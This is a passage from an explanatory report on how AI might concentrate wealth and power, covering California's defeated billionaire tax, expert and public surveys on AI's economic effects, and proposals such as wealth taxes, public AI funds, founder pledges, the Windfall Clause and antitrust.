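If about one in 19 opponents had voted the other way, the tax would have passed. Advertising on this scale could plausibly have changed that many minds. But the tax also faced serious opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union, its medical association and Planned Parenthood. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies ballot measures, told CalMatters that money rarely changes people's core values but can exploit their uncertainty. He also said that voters listen to counterarguments when their own side is divided.

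Other votes that year also suggest that the design of the tax mattered. Californians agreed to extend a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved a graduated income tax with a top rate of 8.4%. Opponents spent far less in those two states, so the results are also consistent with campaign spending having decided the vote in California. But an income tax is more familiar than a tax on assets, and it does not require valuing private companies.

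#### How much the tax would have raised

Supporters expected $100 billion over five years. A Stanford study cited by CBS News put the figure at about $30 billion, partly because billionaires including Brin, Larry Page and Peter Thiel had already left, taking with them $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth.

Those departures explain only part of the difference. If $540 billion was 30% of the total, California's billionaires originally had $1.8 trillion, and a 5% tax would have raised $90 billion, or $63 billion without the people who left. The other $33 billion of the reduction must come from further assumptions about how people would respond or what the state would lose. The tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, so people who left after that date should still have owed it.

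Newsom's main worry was that the state would lose income tax for years after the tax. An open letter from economists who supported the proposal, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, puts the state income tax that billionaires paid between 2019 and 2025 at 1.6% of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth. That is about $22 billion, or a little over $3 billion a year. If every billionaire left and the state lost all of this income tax, it would take most of a decade for the losses to cancel out a tax that raised $30 billion. The loss could be greater if companies and well-paid employees left too, or if billionaires were about to sell a lot of shares.

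#### Dependence on a few taxpayers

Newsom's opposition contributed to the result separately from campaign money, but it was also connected to wealth. California relies heavily on the rich for its income tax, so its politicians have to take their threats to leave seriously. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, ordinary people gained influence because governments needed them. California's government needed a small number of very rich people, which gave them influence even before they spent anything on advertisements. If AI moved more income from workers to a few owners, more governments would depend on a few rich people for tax revenue.

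The opponents also won a more lasting victory when voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which Newsom had endorsed and the same wealthy donors had helped fund. It bans retroactive taxes and new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, and the legislature cannot override it. The healthcare union plans to try again in 2028, but it will also have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.

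## What experts and the public expect

California's vote combined people's views on inequality with their views on one tax. Survey researchers can ask about AI separately, and can ask experts and the public the same question. The answers show how experts are divided and what voters want from politicians, but not whether machines will move income from workers to owners, because no respondent has seen an economy in which machines do most of the work.

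### Specialists in AI risk

In a Delphi study, a group of experts answers the same questions several times. After each round, they read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own answers. The anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and reading the reasons helps clear up misunderstandings about the questions.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI risk, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, respondents spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably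 grave for society, such as "authoritarian lock-in". Respondents did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, then assuming they added pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

"Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" ranked fourth of 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The 80 people who rated it put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18% on average (95% confidence interval: 12% to 25%), or 11% with safeguards. Respondents apparently expect safeguards to help more against the danger from AI developers racing one another, which they put at 17% without safeguards and 7% with them.

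All 272 respondents could also name up to three risks that worried them most. Of these respondents, 23.5% named power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have named each one.

Respondents had different harms in mind, so the 18% should not be read as the chance of a dictatorship. One imagined AI companies buying up housing and mines until ordinary people could not afford to live, and another imagined large companies driving AI startups out of business. The financial threshold is also low by the standards of the AI boom, since Musk's fortune alone fell by more than $600 billion in the summer of 2026. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be far worse than the other outcomes at the same level of their scale.

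The estimate may also be too high because each respondent rated only risks within their own expertise, and people who study a danger for a living tend to think it more likely than others do. About 79% of respondents came from Europe or North America, so the study is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think.

### Forecasts from economists and others

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked for numerical forecasts that people can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute led the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

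Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

| Scenario | Example of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 42% | 41% |
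| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 13% | 18% |

In software, AI has already reached roughly the level of the slow scenario, four years early. The scenarios also cover robots and scientific research, so slow progress overall is still possible. But people who answered by February might now consider that less likely.

Respondents then forecast the American economy, once with everything considered and again on the assumption that each scenario had come true. These are the economists' median forecasts:

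| | Starting figure | 2050, everything considered | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Only the forecasts in the last column assume rapid progress. Those in the column before it take into account how likely each economist thinks rapid progress is. Even the forecasts that assume rapid progress have precedents. The richest 10% of American households last held 80% of the country's wealth in the late 1930s, and growth of 3.5% would be slower than the average between 1951 and 1973. Like Benjamin Jones, most of these economists doubt that growth will become explosive. They point out that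 electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expect shortages of energy and chips.

The forecasts imply that the rich would gain most. If AI progresses rapidly, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7% higher. If total wealth grew in line with the economy, the richest 10% would have about 2.6 times as much as now, and everyone else together about 1.6 times as much. These figures come from separate medians, so no single economist necessarily expects all of them.

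Other groups agreed on the direction of the effects but not on their size. Assuming rapid progress, people who work on AI expected growth of 5.3% in 2050 and a labour share of just 40%. Superforecasters thought rapid progress would barely raise the richest 10%'s share of wealth, from 74.5% to 75%.

Risk specialists see an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while economists expect the richest 10% to gain two percentage points of the nation's wealth by then. The forecasts differ partly because different people were answering different questions. A median forecast also doesn't show unlikely disasters, so someone who saw an 18% chance of extreme concentration could still give a median close to the current trend.

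The economists were unsure of their forecasts. Asked to assume rapid AI progress, they collectively gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Karger and colleagues calculated that the respondents disagreed about the long run mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive, so better AI will not settle the argument by itself.

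Philip Trammell co-wrote the paper, but the economists surveyed expect nothing like the runaway inequality that he and Patel describe. Their forecasts don't refute his model, because it assumes that production no longer depends on people, while in the rapid scenario AI can do most tasks but not all. The scenario also describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. The forecasts end in 2050, and modest differences in returns take much longer to concentrate wealth. In an earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast among 2,778 AI researchers was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. If that is right, the economists' forecasts for 2050 depend heavily on slow adoption.

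Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for experience and location but could not adjust for any unusual interest in AI among them.

### Whether ordinary Americans expect to gain

*How to share AI riches* (The Economist, June 2026) reported that fewer than one in three Americans think AI will make ordinary people richer. The poll behind this figure is hard to identify, but the closest match is an Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May, which asked how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. In that poll, 36% thought this likely (8% very likely and 28% somewhat likely) and 64% thought it unlikely (YouGov, 2026). Adults under 30 were the most hopeful, with 45% thinking it likely, but they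 were also the most worried about losing jobs that they or their families depend on.

A person who expects most households to gain could still answer "unlikely" to a question about "everyone", because some workers would lose their jobs. That answer is compatible with the forecasts of the economists, who expect median income to rise while inequality grows and fewer people work. When Karger and colleagues gave the public the same historical data and the same question about wealth as the economists, the two groups' median forecasts for 2050 were identical, at 75% all things considered and 80% after rapid progress. Much of the apparent gap between expert and public opinion on who will gain may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

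Americans are also more hopeful for themselves than for the country. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens about both between 29 May and 1 June:

| Expected effect of AI | Positive | Negative | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On you personally | 37% | 35% | not offered | 22% |
| On the US economy | 17% | 41% | 22% | 20% |

The pollsters did not ask the first question of the 6% who expected no personal effect. The second question offered a middle option, which explains some of the difference. But if the people who chose it had split evenly between the other two answers, only 28% would have been positive about the economy and 52% would have been negative.

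An Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive campaign group, found that more than half of American workers thought AI at work would "only or mostly benefit business owners and executives". Only 6% thought workers would benefit, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*. One-third expected AI to improve their own jobs. Semafor's *AI exacerbates ‘class divide,’ progressive poll shows* reports that this share was about 40% among people earning $100,000 or more and 19% among those earning under $50,000.

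In September, however, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder. The two results may not conflict, because a translator, for example, might find each page easier to translate and still expect lower pay or no job at all. Groundwork's sponsorship is a reason to look closely at the question's wording, but the wording is a weaker explanation for the divide by income, because rich and poor workers answered the same question.

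### Whom people trust with AI

Americans do not trust companies to manage AI alone, and have little more confidence in their government. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults. Two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use, and large majorities thought companies were promoting AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. By September, most people wanted companies and government to manage AI together, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

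In an October Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and a similar share said the same about keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

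The September CBS survey, in which most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, doesn't necessarily contradict this. People can want that and still care more about their jobs. A question about China alone makes the rivalry look like a higher priority than a list that also includes workers would.

Many Americans are also mistaken about which country leads in AI. Most measurements put American models months ahead, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36% thought China was more advanced and 12% thought the United States was. Politicians who argue for speed because the country is behind may therefore find a receptive audience. The survey also found that 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow the gap.

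In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. That question does not show whether Chinese people expect ordinary households to benefit. Ipsos's online sample in China is also richer and more urban than the country's population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

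### Support for redistribution

Most Americans support redistribution in general terms. In early July, 57% told YouGov that the government should try to reduce the wealth gap between the richest and poorest Americans, and 21% said it should not. In its poll a month earlier, 53% were in favour and 21% against, but the rise in support is small enough to be chance. Neither question mentioned AI or a specific tax, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would vote on one, and Californians rejected their billionaire tax that November.

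Some survey questions may overstate concern. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of respondents were concerned about the government "not having a plan" to protect workers from AI. That wording suggests that no plan exists, and few people would say they were happy about that.

Karger and colleagues described specific policies, including how the government would pay for most of them, and asked whether it should adopt each one:

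| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% sales tax | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

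Both groups read the same descriptions, so wording cannot explain these differences. The economists opposed a job guarantee even though they predicted that it would raise participation in the labour force more than any other policy in the survey, by two percentage points after rapid AI progress. The public may care more about secure work, while economists may worry more about the cost and about what the guaranteed jobs would produce.

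## Taxes, public funds and pledges meant to spread AI wealth

Some plans to share the gains from AI would give people income through benefits paid for by a tax, while others would give them ownership through a fund that hands out shares. Neither approach would give people control over AI companies unless the shares carry votes that the public can influence. Most of the plans are American and would do little for people in countries that have no large AI companies to tax.

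### Taxing capital and inheritance

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. Taxes on income or spending could keep everyone comfortable, but the rich would still own the machines and any power that came with them. They see spreading ownership as the main reason to keep private property at all in an automated economy. Otherwise, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds, with AI managers still competing against one another.

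They think large inheritances are especially good to tax. People care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing bequests should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the living. Governments could use the proceeds to top up small inheritances or give every newborn some capital.

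A 40% tax on a fortune once every 30 years has about the same effect as an annual wealth tax of 1.7%. The American estate tax is 40% above an exemption of $15 million per person, but many rich families use trusts to pay much less. Even a tax that everyone paid in full might be too small. If a group's wealth grew by 7% a year and everyone else's by 5%, an annual tax of about 2% on the group would keep its share of wealth from growing. If those growth rates were 42% and 30%, as they might be under full automation, the tax would have to be more than 8% a year.

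Land and other natural resources are easier to tax, because their owners cannot move them abroad and a tax does not reduce the supply. But the tax cannot exceed what the resource earns. If an acre brings in $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. If the American share were the same, taxing all of that income would raise roughly $1.6 trillion a year, or $4,700 for each resident. The owners of machines and software would still keep everything they earned, so their share of wealth could keep rising.

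A tax on capital has the opposite problem, because people can stop accumulating capital. Albrecht points out that the self-replicating, easily moved robots in Trammell and Patel's scenario are the kind of capital that disappears when a government taxes it. Even if few people still lived on wages, the tax would slow growth. Suppose machines return 30% a year and their owners reinvest two-thirds of that, so the economy grows by 20%. If a tax took 30% of the owners' income and the recipients spent it all, growth would fall to 14%. After ten years the economy would be 3.7 times its original size instead of 6.2 times.

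Most people would probably settle for being 3.7 times richer on average in exchange for a fair share, but a government that feared a rival growing at 20% might not. Competition between the United States and China could therefore make redistribution harder in both countries.

Amodei favours progressive taxation, either in general or aimed at AI companies, but doesn't say what a good tax would look like. He warns other billionaires that if they oppose a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

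### How capital and its owners move

According to Trammell and Patel, full automation would make capital more mobile for three reasons. Factories could go anywhere once they no longer needed skilled workers nearby. New technology might let them operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. And investors could shift their capital faster by building new machines somewhere else. For example, an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment into the other. The other country would then hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but after only seven months at a 100% return.

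This applies mainly to taxes a country levies on machines located there. A government can instead tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is, so moving a factory abroad doesn't reduce the bill. To avoid the tax, the owner has to move, hide the wealth or save less. European wealth taxes mostly work this way, although few are left. Twelve OECD members had a wealth tax in 1990 and four did in 2017, according to the organisation's *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD* (2018).

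Rich people move to avoid wealth taxes when moving is easy. Spain let its regions set wealth-tax rates from 2011, and only Madrid chose zero. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2025) found in *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* that within five years the number of wealthy people in Madrid rose 10% relative to other regions. Moving abroad is harder. Using Swedish and Danish records, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Taxing Top Wealth* that a one-percentage-point increase in the top wealth-tax rate would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%.

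People may respond to wealth taxes more by hiding wealth than by moving. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth there rose by at least 43% within six years. Only about a quarter of the increase came from people moving, and a fifth from higher house prices. Much of the rest was probably wealth people had concealed, since Swiss banks did not report it to the tax authorities. The evidence on saving is more encouraging for supporters of the tax. In *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (2024), Marius Ring found that Norwegian households that owed more wealth tax saved more, apparently to make up for the loss, and worked more to do so.

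None of these taxes was close to 8% a year, and most of the people who paid them had millions, not billions. An American founder would also find it harder to escape a federal tax than a regional one like Spain's, which people could avoid by moving to Madrid. Listed shares are difficult to hide, American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship must pay tax on their unrealised gains. Several billionaires left California ahead of its vote on Proposition 40, but they only had to move to another state.

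### International agreement on tax

Countries have sometimes stopped tax evasion by working together. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Trammell and Patel credit the threat with ending Swiss banking secrecy. More than 100 countries now exchange information about bank accounts automatically.

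Agreement on tax rates has been weaker. In 2021, about 140 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits everywhere. The Trump administration rejected the deal, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. The G20 governments promised in 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich, but set no rate. The economist Gabriel Zucman had proposed that about 3,000 billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, which he expected to raise $200 billion to $250 billion. The United Nations is negotiating a tax treaty that it hopes to finish in 2027, but the United States left the talks in 2025.

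Full automation could make agreement even harder. Today's tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. A haven full of robot factories might grow so large that no country would dare punish it. Trammell and Patel's only real hope is that AI will be good at monitoring agreements and helping governments make believable promises.

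Even a successful agreement might leave most of the money in the countries where it started. Revenue from Zucman's tax would go to the governments of countries with billionaires, and a country with none would receive nothing unless the others chose to share.

### Norway and Alaska

A public wealth fund avoids some of these difficulties by making the public an owner. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and has invested its oil revenue in a national fund since 1996. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government may spend about 3% of it a year and uses the money for public services instead of sending out cheques.

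Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create its Permanent Fund and made the first deposit in 1977, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Since 1982 the fund has paid every resident an annual dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on overall employment, although opponents of such payments often predict that recipients will stop working. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The result is reassuring about small payments, but people might respond differently to one large enough to live on.

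Alaska's dividend has been less secure than its supporters hoped. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of it, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that legislators could set the amount each year. A fund can therefore keep its capital intact while politicians divert the payments.

Oil was also unusually easy to turn into public wealth. Oil deposits can't be moved, so companies had to accept the government's terms to extract them, whereas AI companies can build their next data centre in another country. Norway had surplus revenue to invest, while the American government runs a large deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. These differences explain why most American proposals rely on companies giving shares to the public or on the government taking them.

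### Proposals for an American AI fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a starting point (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). It suggested higher taxes on corporate income as part of a wider shift from taxing labour to taxing capital (Angelo, 2026). It also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Tech Policy Press called the fund's mechanisms vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory. In August the company gave grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop them (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

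A more definite version emerged in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relays a Financial Times report that Altman had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted every leading American developer to do the same. The money would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's. According to Quartz (2026), the plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join. Semafor quotes Trump as saying that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better."

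Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more ambitious bill in June. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, and large companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

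The size of these payments depends on the fund's value and how much of it the government pays out. Amodei imagines an AI industry worth $30 trillion. A fund that owned 10% of it would be worth $3 trillion, and paying out 4% a year would yield $120 billion, or about $350 for each of America's 343 million residents.

| Fund | Value | Annual payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | 4% | $5 |
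| 10% of a $30 trillion industry | $3 trillion | 4% | $350 |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,020 |
| Fund needed to pay $1,000 a month | $103 trillion | 4% | $12,000 |

The fund in the last row would have to be worth more than three times Amodei's entire $30 trillion industry. A fund that owns only AI companies could therefore supplement wages but not replace them. To replace wages, a fund would need to own a large share of the whole economy or get help from taxes. None of these proposals would pay people abroad, and splitting the $120 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $15.

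Sanders's payments also depend on dividends that most AI companies do not pay. A fund with half the shares would receive $350 billion a year only if the companies paid out $700 billion, nearly three times what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. The fund could sell shares instead, but selling 5% of them each year would halve its holding in about 14 years.

### The government as shareholder

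The American government has already become a large investor, mostly without asking Congress. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion. The government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Its stake was later worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, which still left a gain of about $32 billion, or $94 for each American. The public can profit from such deals, but this gain is on paper, and no law requires the government to share it with citizens.

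The strongest objection to government stakes in AI companies is that governments also regulate these companies and buy their products, so ownership gives them a reason to favour some companies over others. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump has considered taking a stake in Nvidia, in which he personally holds shares worth tens of millions of dollars. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. The talks about a stake in OpenAI became public only days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6.

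Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government to take a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. However, Fortune (2026) cites a report that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. The public could also face a conflict of interest. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* supports Sanders's aims but observes that taxpayers would come to depend on companies that build unpopular data centres and replace American workers.

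Sanders would put the fund under seven commissioners, who could use its shareholder votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of the influence they would have. Because the fund would hold half the stock of every large AI company, these seven people could have more control over AI than any founder has now. Amodei's fear that a government might use AI against its citizens would apply to them too.

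Norway's public fund invests only abroad and may own no more than 10% of a company's shares, so politicians cannot easily use it to reward friends at home. An American fund could hold non-voting shares or let an independent manager vote its shares. But a fund designed to keep politicians out of companies cannot also give the public much say in how those companies use AI, so it would spread income and some ownership while leaving control with the founders.

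Trammell and Patel suggest ways to spread ownership without making the state a shareholder. Governments could help small savers pool their money to invest in fast-growing private companies, or use lighter rules and lower taxes to encourage those companies to list their shares. These measures would do much more for a family that has $10,000 to invest than for one that has nothing.

### Pledges by the rich

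All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the pledge in January 2026, when Forbes put each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, making the pledge worth about $21 billion. At the share price on Anthropic's first day of trading, the pledge was worth $133 billion. Spread over 20 years, that would be about $6.6 billion a year, less than the Gates Foundation's $9 billion budget for 2026. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company has promised to match.

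Whether such pledges are kept depends on the people who make them. The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. A critical review by the Institute for Policy Studies, *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), found that the original American signers who were still billionaires had become 166% richer after inflation. They may still keep their promise, because they can give the money away in their wills. The 22 American signers who had died are a fairer test, and only eight of them had given away half their wealth.

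Donors also choose what to support. The Institute for Policy Studies estimated that about 80% of the original signers' gifts had gone to private foundations, which the donors often control. But philanthropy can cross borders more easily than a national fund can. Amodei points out that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, an American government programme against HIV, have saved tens of millions of lives in poor countries.

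In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. The stake would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected before the company went public. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that the fund might support charities or pay "specific populations" directly. Because the fund would be a limited-liability company, it would be exempt from the rule that foundations spend 5% of their assets each year, and it could disclose less than a foundation must. Brian Mittendorf, who studies charities' accounts at Ohio State University, told reporters the announcement was more an intention than an act.

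Amodei has also suggested that companies might keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. That could be generous to people who already work for a successful AI company, but it would not help translators or drivers whose employers had closed.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any profits that were enormous relative to the world economy. The promise would cost little at first because such profits were unlikely, and it might win goodwill from governments and employees. Unlike the American funds, the proposal was meant to benefit humanity as a whole.

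A clause might require a company to pay 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of its profits between 1% and 10%. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company that made $1 trillion a year would owe about $9 billion. One that made $3 trillion would owe about $370 billion, or $45 for every person on Earth. The design would therefore do little about ordinary fortunes or most of today's very large ones.

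No leading AI company has adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest with a 2019 rule that limited its first investors' profits to 100 times what they put in and gave the rest to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the limit and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company's shares. The non-profit now also gains from ordinary success, but it has lost its claim to most of the profits in the extreme case the limit was meant for. Companies are most tempted to rewrite such promises when investors begin to see large profits as a serious possibility.

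### Antitrust and corporate governance

Competition law can limit a company's power without reducing its owners' wealth. The break-up of Standard Oil did not make Rockefeller poorer, because shareholders received stock in all the successor companies. Competition law spreads control of a market and may lower prices for customers in every country, but it does not give people other than the owners a share of the profits.

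Antitrust enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered the company to share some search data with competitors and limited its exclusive contracts, including those for its AI model Gemini. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become serious competitors during the case. That is a good argument for patience with search engines, but a weaker one if a single company automated AI research, since its lead might be decisive long before a court ruled.

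Some people would rather regulate an AI monopoly than prevent one. Trammell and Patel cite a 2025 proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. A merger would avoid duplicated work and the pressure to race, and ordinary people could buy shares. But anyone who captured the regulator would then need to control only one company, or a few.

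Anthropic has tried to restrain itself with an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. This limits what the founders can do with their 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

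These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who want quick profits, but they offer the public few rights. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the company is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must weigh investors' interests against a wider public good. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so neither a government in Africa nor a worker who lost a job to Claude could do so.

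Governments outside the United States can regulate what American companies sell in their markets. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest technology platforms, and the EU can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. The EU can do this because companies do not want to lose its 450 million customers, whereas a small, poor country has much less leverage because companies would lose far less by leaving.
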